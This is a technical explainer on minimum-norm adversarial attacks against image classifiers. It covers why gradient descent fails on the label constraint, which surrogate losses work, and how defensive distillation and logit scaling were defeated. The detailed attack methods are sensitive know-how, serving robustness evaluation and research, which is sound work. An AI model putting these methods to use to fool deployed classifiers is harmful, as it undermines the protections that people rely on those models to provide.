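# Minimum-norm adversarial attacks: why plain gradient descent fails and how penalty methods replace the misclassification constraint

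## The minimum-norm problem and why gradient descent cannot solve it as stated

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives it the wrong label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first described them in image classifiers, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found an altered copy that the network got wrong but a person could hardly tell from the original. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest alteration that does this. The size of that alteration measures how close the model is to an error on that image, so people who evaluate robustness want to know it for many images and models.

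The usual setting is white-box, meaning the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights and can therefore compute gradients through it. The obvious tool is then gradient descent, the same method used to train the network's weights. It makes a function smaller by repeatedly computing the gradient (the list of the function's slopes, one per coordinate) and taking a small step in the opposite direction. An attack uses these steps to change the image's pixels while keeping the weights fixed.

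Gradient descent fails on the minimum-norm problem as textbooks and papers state it, for two reasons. The first concerns the form of the constraint and is easy to fix. The second concerns constraints in general, and most published attacks differ mainly in how they handle it.

### Classifiers, logits and norms

A classifier receives an image x as a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, with one number per pixel for greyscale and three for colour. The network uses them to compute one score, called a logit, for each of the K classes, written Z₁(x) to Z_K(x). The softmax function turns the logits into positive probabilities that sum to 1 by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The predicted label is the argmax, the index of the largest probability, which is also the index of the largest logit because softmax preserves order.

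The margin is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit. It is positive when the model labels the input correctly and negative when it does not. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the margin is zero.

An attacker needs a norm to compare the sizes of two alterations, and the literature uses four. The l0 norm counts the coordinates that changed, the l1 norm adds up the absolute changes, the l2 norm is Euclidean length, and the l∞ norm is the largest single change. Which of two alterations is smaller can depend on the norm. In MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 28 × 28 = 784 greyscale pixels, turning one pixel from black to white has size 1 in every norm. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.01 has size 784 in l0, 7.84 in l1, 0.28 in l2 and 0.01 in l∞. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built attacks for l0, l2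 and l∞ but declined to say which norm best matches human perception, since in their view none matches it perfectly.

### The formal problem

Write δ for the perturbation and y for the true label. The untargeted problem is:

minimise ‖δ‖

subject to argmax Z(x + δ) ≠ y

and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d.

The second line is the misclassification constraint. The third is the box constraint, which keeps every pixel in its valid range. The box constraint causes little trouble. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) clips any pixel that falls outside the range. The formula also ignores that stored images allow only 256 levels per pixel. Carlini and Wagner solve the continuous problem and round afterwards. If rounding spoils the result, they repair it by changing one pixel value at a time, which never failed in their experiments.

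A targeted attack replaces the misclassification constraint with argmax Z(x + δ) = t for a chosen wrong class t. The margin is then the largest other logit minus the target's, which again turns negative on success. Both Szegedy and colleagues and Carlini and Wagner posed the problem this way. Carlini and Wagner regard the untargeted attack as a quicker and often less accurate version of running a targeted attack at every wrong class and keeping the closest result. Targeting every wrong class takes nine runs per image when there are ten classes. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 classes, they sampled 100 targets instead. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) use a target to steer the search but also count any other wrong label found along the way as a success.

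*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) points out that if the model already mislabels x, the answer is δ = 0. The smallest perturbation need not be unique. Strictly speaking, it may not even exist, because a point exactly on the boundary is a tie and any misclassified point just past it has a slightly closer neighbour that is also misclassified. In practice the distance to the boundary is what matters, and attackers aim slightly beyond the boundary to make sure the label changes. *An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack* (2019) builds a small offset into the constraint for this purpose.

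A toy case makes the rest easier to follow. Suppose an input has two features and no box constraint, and the attacker adds a to the first feature and b to the second. Let the margin be

margin = 2 − 3a − 4b.

At the original input, a = b = 0 and the true class leads by 2. The decision boundary is the line 3a + 4b = 2. The shortest l2 route to a line is perpendicular to it, which here means moving in the direction (3, 4). That vector has length 5, so the margin drops by 5 for every unit travelled, and the boundary lies 2/5 = 0.4 away, at (0.24, 0.32). Other norms give other answers:

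| Norm | A closest boundary point | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| l2 | (0.24, 0.32) | 0.4 |
| l∞ | (0.286, 0.286) | 0.286 |
| l1 | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| l0 | (0, 0.5) | 1 |

Each of the first three distances is the margin divided by the dual norm of the margin's gradient. The l2 norm is its own dual, and l1 and l∞ are duals of each other, so the divisors are 5 for l2, 7 for l∞ and 4 for l1. On a real network the margin is not linear, so this rule gives only an estimate. Pintor and colleagues use the estimate to guess how far away the boundary is before they have found it.

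### What the distances are for

An attack that finds a misclassified point gives an upper bound on the true minimum distance, because the minimum can be no larger than the distance to that point. In the toy case, finding a misclassified point just beyond (0, 0.5) shows that the l2 distance is at most about 0.5, though the true distance is smaller. Other methods prove a lower bound instead. Carlini and Wagner call that approach sound but substantially harder, and say that every attempt up to their time relied on approximations. They also note that a weak attack may give an upper bound too loose to be useful.

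These distances, collected over a test set, give the robustness-perturbation curve, which shows the share of inputs still classified correctly as the allowed perturbation size grows. Suppose an attack on five images returns distances of 0 (the model was already wrong), 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9. Then accuracy is 80% with no perturbation, 60% at a perturbation size of 0.25, 20% at 0.5, and zero at 1. One run per image yields the whole curve, which is the main advantage that Pintor and colleagues claim for minimum-norm attacks. Any error in the distances makes them too large, so the measured curve is an upper bound on the model's true accuracy at each perturbation size.

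The whole curve is useful because two models' curves can cross, so the model that looks stronger at one budget can look weaker at another. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, compares them at one reference budget per norm. When Scionis and colleagues varied the l2 budget on models for CIFAR-10 (small colour images in ten classes), 17 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking.

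### The constraint is a step function

A standard way to handle a constraint is to add a penalty for breaking it. Let I(δ) be 1 while the model still gives the right label and 0 once it gives a wrong one. The attacker could then try to minimise

J(δ) = ‖δ‖² + c · I(δ),

where ‖δ‖ is the l2 norm, squared so that its gradient exists everywhere, and c is a positive constant. Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*, write down an objective of this kind, with the plain norm in place of its square, before setting it aside because nobody can compute the gradient they would need.

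J itself is a good objective. In the toy case, J equals c at the original input and falls to 0.16 just past (0.24, 0.32), so any c above 0.16 puts the lowest value of J in the right place. An oracle that could minimise J would therefore solve the problem.

Unlike such an oracle, gradient descent relies on the gradient of J, which the misclassification penalty I does not affect. Close enough to any point off the boundary, the label does not change, so I is constant there and its gradient is zero. On the boundary itself I jumps and has no gradient, but the boundary is infinitely thin and a descent path will almost never land on it exactly. So wherever the gradient of J exists, it equals 2δ, the gradient of the size term alone, and does not depend on c. Carlini and Wagner remark that with c = 0 gradient descent never moves off the original image. With a yes-or-no penalty, the same is true for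 every value of c, however large.

What happens next depends on the starting point. From the original input, δ = 0, the gradient is zero and nothing moves. A small random nudge doesn't help, since descent shrinks the nudge back to nothing. Suppose instead that the attacker starts from a point the model already gets wrong, say (0.6, 0.8). With a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies δ by 0.8. Taking c = 10:

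| Step | l2 length of δ | Margin | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | −3.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.800 | −2.00 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.640 | −1.20 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.512 | −0.56 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.410 | −0.05 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.328 | 0.36 | 10.11 |

At the fifth step, the perturbation crosses back over the boundary and J jumps from 0.17 to 10.11. The gradient at step 4 did not reflect the coming jump, and the gradient at step 5 still points toward the original input, so descent continues to δ = 0.

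Keeping the last misclassified point gives a perturbation of length 0.41, which is nearly optimal, but only because the starting point happened to lie on the line through the best answer. From (1, 0), the perturbation shrinks along the first axis, where the boundary lies at 0.667. No step size produces a shorter misclassified perturbation from that start, because following the gradient 2δ only shortens the perturbation without changing its direction. Finding the closest boundary point requires moving along the boundary, and this gradient contains no information about which way the boundary runs.

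The attacker also cannot recover the missing slope numerically by nudging each feature and checking whether the label changes. At the original input of the toy case, nudging either feature by 0.001 does not change the label. The smallest nudge to a single feature that does change it is 0.5, which is too large to measure a local slope.

This is the usual situation for a hard-label attacker, who can submit inputs to a model but sees only the winning label. *Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks* (2021) defines a function equal to 1 on success and 0 otherwise, and makes it the constraint of the minimum-distance problem. *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (2024) notes that the margin, when viewed through labels alone, becomes a Heaviside function, which steps from one constant value to another. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box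 Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) plots the attack loss for a small three-layer network. The loss is a continuous surface when computed from logits, but a set of flat regions separated by steps when computed from labels.

Cheng and colleagues also found a way to work with labels only. For each direction, they use bisection to find how far the attacker must travel before the label flips, and they search for the direction that minimises this distance. In the toy case the distance is 0.667 along the first axis, 0.5 along the second and 0.4 along (0.6, 0.8). It varies smoothly in between, so its slope can be estimated. On MNIST their attack reached an average l2 distance of 1.011 after about 126,000 queries per image, against 0.992 for Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack. On ImageNet it reached 3.11 after about 237,000 queries, against 1.94. By comparison, *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony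 and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of gradient-based attacks, allows each attack 2,000 queries per image, counting each forward or backward pass through the model as one query. The problem can therefore be solved despite the step function, but this takes far more queries, and on large images the perturbation found is also larger than the white-box attack's.

A white-box attacker does not have to write the constraint in terms of the label, because the logits are also available and change smoothly, or nearly so, with the pixels. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) makes the same distinction between white-box attackers, who optimise with gradients, and attackers who see only the top label and so cannot. The white-box attacker can therefore replace the yes-or-no constraint with a surrogate, a function that has useful gradients. But Cheng and colleagues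 point out that gradient-boosted decision trees have no gradients, so even an attacker with full access to such a model cannot use gradient descent on it.

### A usable gradient still leaves the constraint to enforce

Suppose the attacker instead requires the margin to be negative. For an untargeted attack, this constraint is equivalent to the previous one except at ties. In the toy case, the constraint function now has gradient (−3, −4) everywhere, which removes the first obstacle.

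Gradient descent still does not solve the problem, because it minimizes one function and here there are two. Descent on the norm stays at the original input, as before. Descent on the margin crosses the boundary but then keeps going, since nothing limits the size of the perturbation. Cinà and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between two objectives, where lowering the loss produces confident misclassification but a large perturbation, and lowering the norm does the reverse. Stopping at the crossing would work in the toy case, but only because the boundary is straight and the steepest path meets it at a right angle. On a network the path bends, and the first point where it crosses the boundary is seldom the one nearest the original input.

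Projected gradient descent is a standard method for constrained optimisation. After each gradient step, it replaces the current point with the nearest point in the allowed set, which here is the set of misclassified inputs. If the method starts from the original input, the gradient of the squared norm of the perturbation is zero, so the gradient step changes nothing. The projection must then find the misclassified point nearest to the original input. This is the minimum-norm problem itself, so the method would finish in one step, but only if we could already solve that problem.

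The formula that gave (0.24, 0.32) projects a point onto a straight boundary, but there is no such formula for a deep network. Szegedy and colleagues called the exact computation "a hard problem" in 2013. *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019), a survey, describes finding an optimal solution as computationally challenging, especially for neural networks. In 2026, Scionis and colleagues still state that the problem has no closed-form solution.

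Part of the difficulty is that the misclassified set is generally not convex. Even when every logit is linear, the correctly classified region is an intersection of half-planes, and the misclassified set is everything outside it. If we temporarily add a third class to the toy case, and its logit catches up with the true class's at a = −0.5, a search that heads left will settle at (−0.5, 0), at distance 0.5. It will stay there because every nearby misclassified point is farther from the original input, even though a closer one lies on the opposite side, at distance 0.4. Real networks also have curved decision boundaries, so Pintor and colleagues expect their attack to reach a good local optimum but do not guarantee that it is the global one.

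General-purpose methods for constrained optimisation can enforce a differentiable constraint directly. *Nonlinear Optimization with GPU-Accelerated Neural Network Constraints* (2025) uses this attack as a test problem and includes the network itself as a constraint. The networks are MNIST classifiers with seven layers and 128 to 8,192 neurons per hidden layer, built from smooth functions such as the hyperbolic tangent. The claim here is only that gradient descent, which needs little computation and scales to large networks, has no built-in way to enforce such a constraint, so a way to do this has to be added.

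Matyasko and Chau also note that the l0, l1 and l∞ norms are not differentiable everywhere. This is a difficulty for attacks in those norms, but it comes from the objective, not the misclassification constraint. Attacks in the l2 norm don't have this problem and still face the other two obstacles.

### How the literature words the difficulty

Papers usually explain the difficulty in one sentence, and their explanations differ. Carlini and Wagner say that existing algorithms struggle because the misclassification constraint is "highly non-linear". Rony and colleagues say that argmax is "not differentiable" and so not readily suited to gradient-based optimisation. Cinà and colleagues say that the problem "cannot be solved directly by gradient descent" because the constraint is non-differentiable. Cheng and colleagues, writing about the label-only setting, refer to a "non-continuous step function".

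The last of these seems the most accurate. Non-linearity is not an obstacle in itself, since gradient descent routinely trains highly non-linear networks. Non-differentiability is closer, but gradient descent can also work on functions that lack a derivative at some points. The ReLU, the most common building block of these networks at the time of Carlini and Wagner's paper, returns the larger of its input and zero, and has no derivative at zero. Gradient descent still works because the ReLU has a slope on one side of zero. It fails on the label function because that function is flat on both sides of the boundary, and the missing derivative on the boundary itself hardly matters.

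Taken alone, the explanation from Cinà and colleagues is also incomplete, because it suggests that gradient descent would work if the constraint were differentiable. Rony and colleagues replace the argmax with an inequality on the logits early in their paper, but they still need most of the remaining method to satisfy that inequality at the smallest possible distance.

### Why the fixed-budget attack is easier

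The contrast with the other main family of attacks helps to locate the second obstacle. A fixed-budget attack swaps the roles of size and misclassification. The attacker sets a limit ε in advance and looks for the most damaging perturbation within it:

minimise L(x + δ, y)

subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d,

where L is a loss that falls as the model gets closer to a mistake. (Some papers flip the sign and maximise.) The constraint set is now a norm ball, and projecting onto a ball is cheap. For l∞, clip every coordinate of δ to the range from −ε to ε. For l2, if δ is too long, scale it down to length ε. For l0, keep the ε largest changes and set the others to zero. The l1 ball takes a little more work, and Pintor and colleagues use an efficient published algorithm for it. Clipping to the box afterwards does no harm, since the original image lies inside the box and clipping can only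 bring each pixel closer to it.

So projected gradient descent works here without modification. In the toy case, with the margin as the loss, an l2 budget of 0.5 and a step size of 0.1, the first step goes from (0, 0) to (0.3, 0.4), where the margin is −0.5 and the attack has succeeded. The second step goes to (0.6, 0.8), and the projection returns it to (0.3, 0.4), as it does after every later step. With a budget of 0.3, the attack settles at (0.18, 0.24), where the margin is still 0.5, so it fails.

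Each of those two runs shows only whether the attack succeeds at one budget. The first returned a perturbation of length 0.5, although 0.4 would have been enough, because the fixed-budget problem does not favor shorter perturbations within the budget. Rony and colleagues note that solving the minimum-norm problem is equivalent to solving the fixed-budget problem for every ε, which makes the minimum-norm problem more general and harder.

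An attacker can use a fixed-budget attack to find the minimum norm by searching over ε. Cinà and colleagues do this to compare both families on equal terms. They double the budget after a failure and halve it after a success until they have one of each, then bisect between them, for ten runs in all. For l2 they start at ε = 1. In the toy case, the search succeeds at 1 and 0.5, fails at 0.25, and after seven bisections narrows the answer to between 0.398 and 0.401. However, the ten runs must share the 2,000 queries, which leaves about 200 for each.

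The first obstacle applies to fixed-budget attacks too. If L were the yes-or-no indicator, its gradient would vanish throughout the correctly classified part of the ball, and projected gradient descent would never leave the centre. The attack therefore needs a different loss, and the choice matters. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proves that the search for a misclassified point inside a norm ball splits into separate differentiable problems, one for each wrong class. Each problem maximises the wrong class's logit minus the true class's. If the largest value over all wrong classes is positive, the perturbation that achieves it is an adversarial example; otherwise the ball contains none. The guarantee requires exact maximisation, which is not feasible for deep networks, but the result still shows that the logit difference is the right quantity to maximise.

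Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, lacks that guarantee. The same work constructs a case in which maximising this standard surrogate misses the optimal perturbation, while using the logit differences finds it. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error, so a defender who lowers it forces the error down, but an attacker who raises it may leave the error unchanged.

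## Choosing a differentiable measure of misclassification

A white-box attacker replaces the yes-or-no constraint with a differentiable surrogate f, computed from the network's outputs. Carlini and Wagner require f to be zero or negative exactly when the model assigns the target class. Its gradient must also guide the attack all the way from the original image to the decision boundary. The attacker adds c·f to the size of the perturbation and keeps the penalty weight c fixed during a run, so the gradient should be non-zero and keep roughly the same magnitude throughout. Otherwise, a weight that suits the beginning of the run will be wrong by the end.

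The obvious candidate is cross-entropy, and Szegedy and colleagues used a loss of this kind. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates.

### The seven functions

F_t is the softmax probability of the target class, and F_o is the largest probability among the other classes. Z_t and Z_o are the corresponding logits. The notation u⁺ means max(u, 0), and softplus(u) = log(1 + e^u) is a smooth approximation to this function. CE is the cross-entropy for the target class, −log F_t.

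| Function | Formula as printed | Built from | Correct sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | −CE + 1 | cross-entropy | no |
| f5 | −log(2F_t − 2) | cross-entropy | no |
| f2 | (F_o − F_t)⁺ | probabilities | yes |
| f3 | softplus(F_o − F_t) − log 2 | probabilities | yes |
| f4 | (0.5 − F_t)⁺ | probabilities | in one direction |
| f6 | (Z_o − Z_t)⁺ | logits | yes |
| f7 | softplus(Z_o − Z_t) − log 2 | logits | yes |

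Two of these functions, f1 and f5, cannot work as printed. Since f1 equals 1 + log F_t, it is negative when the target's probability is below about 0.37 and reaches its maximum of 1 when that probability is 1. Minimising it would therefore push the image away from the target. The function f5 takes the logarithm of 2F_t − 2, which is undefined because a probability never exceeds 1 and so 2F_t − 2 is never positive.

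Both are presumably misprints, because both functions reached the target on every image in the experiment below. The natural corrections are to flip the sign of the cross-entropy term in f1 and to drop the "− 2" in f5. But the corrected functions differ only by a constant, which doesn't affect the gradient, so they should have produced the same results, and they did not. The experiment therefore used at least one function that the paper does not show, and there is little point in interpreting the difference between the results for f1 and f5.

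The flaw in f4 is milder. If F_t is at least 0.5, no other class can have a larger probability, so f4 = 0 guarantees success. But with more than two classes, an attack can succeed while f4 is still positive. For example, if the target has probability 0.4 and two other classes have 0.3 each, the model already assigns the target class, but f4 is 0.1, so an attack that relies on it will keep perturbing the input.

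### What the experiment found

Carlini and Wagner tested each of the seven functions on 1,000 random MNIST instances with an l2 attack. For every image they searched over c in 20 rounds, each with 10,000 steps of Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes. They also tested each function with three ways of keeping pixels between 0 and 1. A change of variables writes each pixel as (tanh(w) + 1)/2, which always lies in that range, and optimizes w. Clipped descent allows the pixel value to go outside the range but clips it inside f. Projected descent clips the pixel itself after each step.

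These are the results for randomly chosen target classes, as mean l2 distortion with the success rate in brackets:

| Function | Change of variables | Clipped descent | Projected descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 4.35 (100%) | 5.21 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) |
| f2 | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) |
| f3 | 3.47 (44%) | 9.55 (63%) | 15.84 (74%) |
| f4 | 4.03 (55%) | 7.49 (71%) | 7.60 (71%) |
| f5 | 3.58 (100%) | 4.20 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) |
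| f6 | 3.47 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) | 3.41 (100%) |
| f7 | 3.53 (100%) | 4.14 (100%) | 3.43 (100%) |

f2 has the smallest mean distortion in the table, but it is one of the worst functions. The means cover only successful attacks, and with the change of variables f2 succeeded on 44% of images, very likely the easy ones. When the attack aimed at the hardest target class for each image, f2 looked even better, with a mean distortion of 2.93 against 6.03 for f6, but its success rate was 18% against 100%. A median that counts each failure as an infinite distance would avoid this problem. The median for f2 would be infinite in both cases, because it failed on more than half of the images.

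Among the functions that always succeeded, the two logit functions and f5 are within about 3% of one another for random targets, while f1 is 20% to 27% worse than f6. The choice of function matters more than how the box constraint is handled, at least for the good functions. Carlini and Wagner found the same ordering on CIFAR-10 but did not report the numbers.

Their own summary is somewhat stronger than this. They describe a factor of three between the best function and the worst, and call cross-entropy the worst. But the large factors come from f2, f3 and f4, whose means are hard to compare with anything, and cross-entropy is the worst only among the functions that never failed. The table's distances may also be squared. The paper's finished l2 attack, which uses essentially f6, has a mean distance of 1.76 for random targets on MNIST, about half the 3.47 in this table, and the table's entries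 for f6 are close to the squares of the later distances. If the distances are squared, taking square roots would keep the ordering but roughly halve the percentage gap between f1 and f6.

### Why the logit functions do better

The softmax saturates once one logit leads the others by a wide margin. The probability of that class is then nearly 1, the rest are nearly 0, and small changes to the image barely move any of them. Carlini and Wagner examined the straight line from each original image to its adversarial version, for the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10. The target class's logit rose almost linearly along the line, with a correlation above 0.9, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is flat at first and steep near the boundary.

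The toy case from the previous section shows how large the effect can be. If we treat it as a two-class problem and multiply its logits by 10, the margin becomes 20 − 30a − 40b and the network is very confident, but the nearest boundary point is still 0.4 away. The table gives the length of each function's gradient along the shortest route to the boundary. The last column is for an untargeted attack, which tries to raise the cross-entropy of the true class instead of lowering that of the target.

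| Distance travelled | Margin | Gradient of margin | Gradient of 0.5 − F_t | Gradient of target's cross-entropy | Gradient of true class's cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 50 | 0.0000001 | 50 | 0.0000001 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 50 | 0.002 | 50 | 0.002 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 50 | 0.33 | 49.7 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 50 | 12.5 | 25 | 25 |

Suppose the attacker measures size by the plain l2 norm, whose gradient has length 1 everywhere except at the original image. To leave the original image, c times the length of f's gradient must exceed 1. If f is the margin, any c above 0.02 is enough from the start all the way to the boundary. If f is 0.5 − F_t, c has to be about 10 million. At the boundary, this weight makes the gradient of the misclassification term more than 100 million times as large as that of the size term, so descent moves in the direction that lowers f fastest, regardless of the perturbation's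 size.

Carlini and Wagner measured the same thing on real networks. The average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ around the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, a ratio of roughly half a million, so no single weight c suits both points. When they let c range from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, the average c required for f4 was 10⁶.

They apply this explanation to f1 as well as f4, but it fits f1 less well. The gradient of F_t contains F_t as a factor, which is why it is tiny at the start. The gradient of −log F_t divides by F_t, so the tiny factor cancels, and the fifth column of the table shows no loss of slope at the original image. The success rates also support this, since f1 never failed and f4 often did. Something else must explain the larger distortion of f1, but the misprint makes it hard to know what.

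Cross-entropy does vanish in the untargeted attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out the gradient for true class y and softmax probabilities p:

∇CE = −(1 − p_y) ∇Z_y + Σ p_i ∇Z_i, summed over the wrong classes i.

When p_y is close to 1, every coefficient is close to 0, and the computer may round the whole gradient to exactly zero. Croce and Hein showed this on a published CIFAR-10 defence, using 1,000 test images and a fixed-budget l∞ attack of 100 steps. They divided the model's logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, which never changes a predicted label and so leaves the model's robustness unchanged. At the original scale, nearly every coordinate of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits was enough to make the estimate of the model's robustness much more accurate.

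### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, a well-known defence, owed its reputation to saturation. The defender first trains a network whose logits are divided by a constant T, the temperature, before they enter the softmax. The defender then trains a second network of the same shape to reproduce the first network's probabilities on the training images, again dividing by T. In use, the second network runs without the division. In early tests, the defence reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

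During training, the second network compensates for the division by learning logits about T times larger, so removing the division afterwards saturates the softmax. With T = 100, Carlini and Wagner measured an average sum of absolute logits of 482, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. Single-precision arithmetic rounds e^(−m) to zero once m exceeds about 104, so on many images the losing classes' probabilities become exactly zero, and so do the gradients that software computes through them. The target's cross-entropy has the same problem. The factor of F_t in its gradient cancels algebraically, but software cannot cancel it after rounding F_t to zero. For this reason, the attack of Szegedy and colleagues stopped without making progress.

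Replacing the cross-entropy with a logit function was enough to make that attack work again. Carlini and Wagner also point out that an attacker could divide the logits by T before the softmax. Their own l2 attack succeeded on every image for the distilled networks. With random targets, the mean distance rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. They conclude that distillation adds almost no value. This slightly understates the CIFAR-10 result, where the distance nearly doubled, but that is still far less protection than the earlier success rates implied. They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. The mean distance had essentially no correlation with the temperature (−0.05), although the older attacks failed more often as the temperature rose.

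JSMA, an older attack that changes a few pixels at a time, failed on distilled networks even in the version that uses logits. It adds up a pixel's effect on all the classes other than the target. If changing a pixel raises the target's logit by 10 but raises the logit of a very unlikely class by 15, JSMA does not change the pixel, even though that class would remain very unlikely. The margin avoids this mistake because it compares the target's logit only with the highest logit among the other classes. The one-step fast gradient sign method also failed, even after the logits were divided by T, and Carlini and Wagner say they cannot explain why.

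### The hinge and its confidence parameter

For their finished l2 attack, Carlini and Wagner modified f6 slightly:

f(x′) = max(Z_o − Z_t, −κ).

With κ = 0, this is f6, the hinge. It falls steadily until the model assigns the target class and is flat after that, so once the attack succeeds, only the size term has a gradient. With a larger κ, f keeps falling until the target leads its nearest rival by κ, and the attack returns an image that the model misclassifies with more confidence. For an untargeted attack, the untargeted margin replaces Z_o − Z_t.

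A minimum-norm attack should use κ = 0, because extra confidence requires extra distance. In the original toy case, κ = 1 moves the goal from the line 3a + 4b = 2 to the line 3a + 4b = 3, which increases the distance to the nearest solution from 0.4 to 0.6. A positive κ is meant to help attacks transfer, so that an adversarial image made for one model also fools another. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST models on separate halves of the training data and varied κ from 0 to 40. The share of images that transferred rose linearly up to κ = 20 and then levelled off near 100%. Transfer to a distilled model reached 100% only at κ = 40. This gave them a second way to break distillation, without using the distilled model's gradients.

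### Dependence on scale, and changes of runner-up

The margin does not saturate, but it depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying every logit by 10 leaves all labels and distances unchanged but makes the margin and its gradient 10 times larger, so a penalty weight that worked before is now 10 times too strong. The effect of κ also changes. In the rescaled toy case, κ = 1 moves the solution only 0.02 beyond the boundary, instead of 0.2. Croce and Hein add that a defender could in principle use extreme rescaling to mask the gradient of this loss too, and Rony and colleagues repeat the warning when they choose the constraint for their minimum-norm attack.

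The gradient of the untargeted margin also jumps whenever a different class becomes the runner-up. In the three-class version of the toy case, let the margin over the third class be 2 + 4a, so that the second and third classes are tied at the original input. A tiny nudge can then make either one the runner-up, so the boundary the attack finds may depend on noise. The steepest route points along (3, 4) to a boundary 0.4 away if the runner-up is the second class, and left to a boundary 0.5 away if it is the third.

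Smoothing the hinge, as f7 does, removes the corner at the boundary but not the one where two wrong classes tie, because that jump in the gradient comes from taking the largest of the other logits. Cross-entropy has no such jump because it weights the gradients of all the wrong classes by their probabilities. At the tie, though, the weighted sum points along (−1, 4), which doesn't lead directly to either boundary. The other remedy is to run a separate targeted attack for each of several wrong classes.

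### Dividing out the scale

Croce and Hein deal with the scale by dividing the margin by another difference of logits. Sort the logits from largest to smallest and call them Z₍₁₎, Z₍₂₎, Z₍₃₎ and so on. Their Difference of Logits Ratio is

DLR = −(Z_y − largest other logit) / (Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎).

The DLR loss has a minus sign because a fixed-budget attack maximises it. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the model is right and is positive only when the model is wrong. Rony and colleagues drop the minus sign to obtain DLR⁺, which has a maximum of 1 and is negative exactly when the model is wrong. They then replace the misclassification constraint with DLR⁺ < 0.

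Suppose three classes have logits 5, 3 and 1, and the first is the true class. The margin is 2, and the largest and third-largest logits differ by 4, so DLR⁺ is 2/4. Multiplying all the logits by 10 gives 20/40, which is the same value.

| Measure | Logits 5, 3, 1 | Logits 50, 30, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 2 | 20 |
| Cross-entropy of the true class | 0.14 | 0.000000002 |
| DLR | −0.5 | −0.5 |
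| DLR⁺ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Adding the same number to every logit makes no difference either, though this is equally true of the margin and of cross-entropy.

Because of the division, DLR needs at least three classes. The division also lets the attack lower DLR⁺ without approaching the boundary. For example, if the third logit drops from 1 to −1, the margin is still 2, but DLR⁺ falls from 0.5 to 0.33. Croce and Hein describe the denominator as a bias toward changing the decision, because the loss favours points where the top two classes are close together and the third is well behind. That seems right near the boundary, but farther away the attack may use steps to lower the logit of a class that does not matter. The gradient also still jumps when the second and third classes change places.

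The targeted version needs a different denominator. If the loss divided Z_y − Z_t by Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎ and the target ranked third on a correctly classified image, the numerator and denominator would be identical, so the loss would be constant at −1 and its gradient would be zero. Croce and Hein therefore replace Z₍₃₎ with the average of the third and fourth logits.

Croce and Hein compared cross-entropy, the margin and DLR on 43 models trained for l∞ robustness, using Auto-PGD (APGD), their projected-gradient attack that sets its own step size. Average robust accuracy, the share of images that survive the attack, was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin and 48.53% with DLR, where lower means a stronger attack. The division in DLR therefore improved on the margin by only about one point on average. Its main benefit was on individual models, where the margin was up to 21% worse than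 DLR and never more than 5% better. For models trained for l2 robustness, the differences between losses were marginal. All of these results are for fixed-budget attacks. A minimum-norm attack with a penalty weight has more to gain from a stable scale, because the weight multiplies the loss directly, but this experiment does not measure that gain.

### When half of the margin misleads the attack

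The margin has another weakness that rescaling cannot fix. An untargeted attack lowers the margin by both raising the rival class's logit and lowering the true class's, so its search direction is the sum of two gradients. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) found in *Imbalanced Gradients* that one gradient can overwhelm the other and send the attack in the wrong direction.

Their example has a single input feature, two classes and a budget of 2 in either direction. At the starting point, moving right lowers the true class's logit, while moving left raises the rival's. The true class's logit has the larger gradient, so the attack moves right and ends at +2, where the model is still correct. The adversarial examples are on the left, where the true class's logit rises but the rival's rises more.

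To measure the effect on images, Ma and colleagues take the pixels where the two gradients have opposite signs and split them into two groups by which gradient is larger in magnitude. They add up the absolute values of the combined gradient in each group, then divide the larger total by the smaller to get the Gradient Imbalance Ratio. For example, suppose there are two such pixels. On the first, the rival's term contributes +0.5 and the true class's term −2, for a combined −1.5. On the second, they contribute +1 and −0.5, for a combined +0.5. The ratio is then 1.5/0.5 = 3. On CIFAR-10, some defences had much higher ratios than an ordinary network or one with standard adversarial training (training on attacked images).

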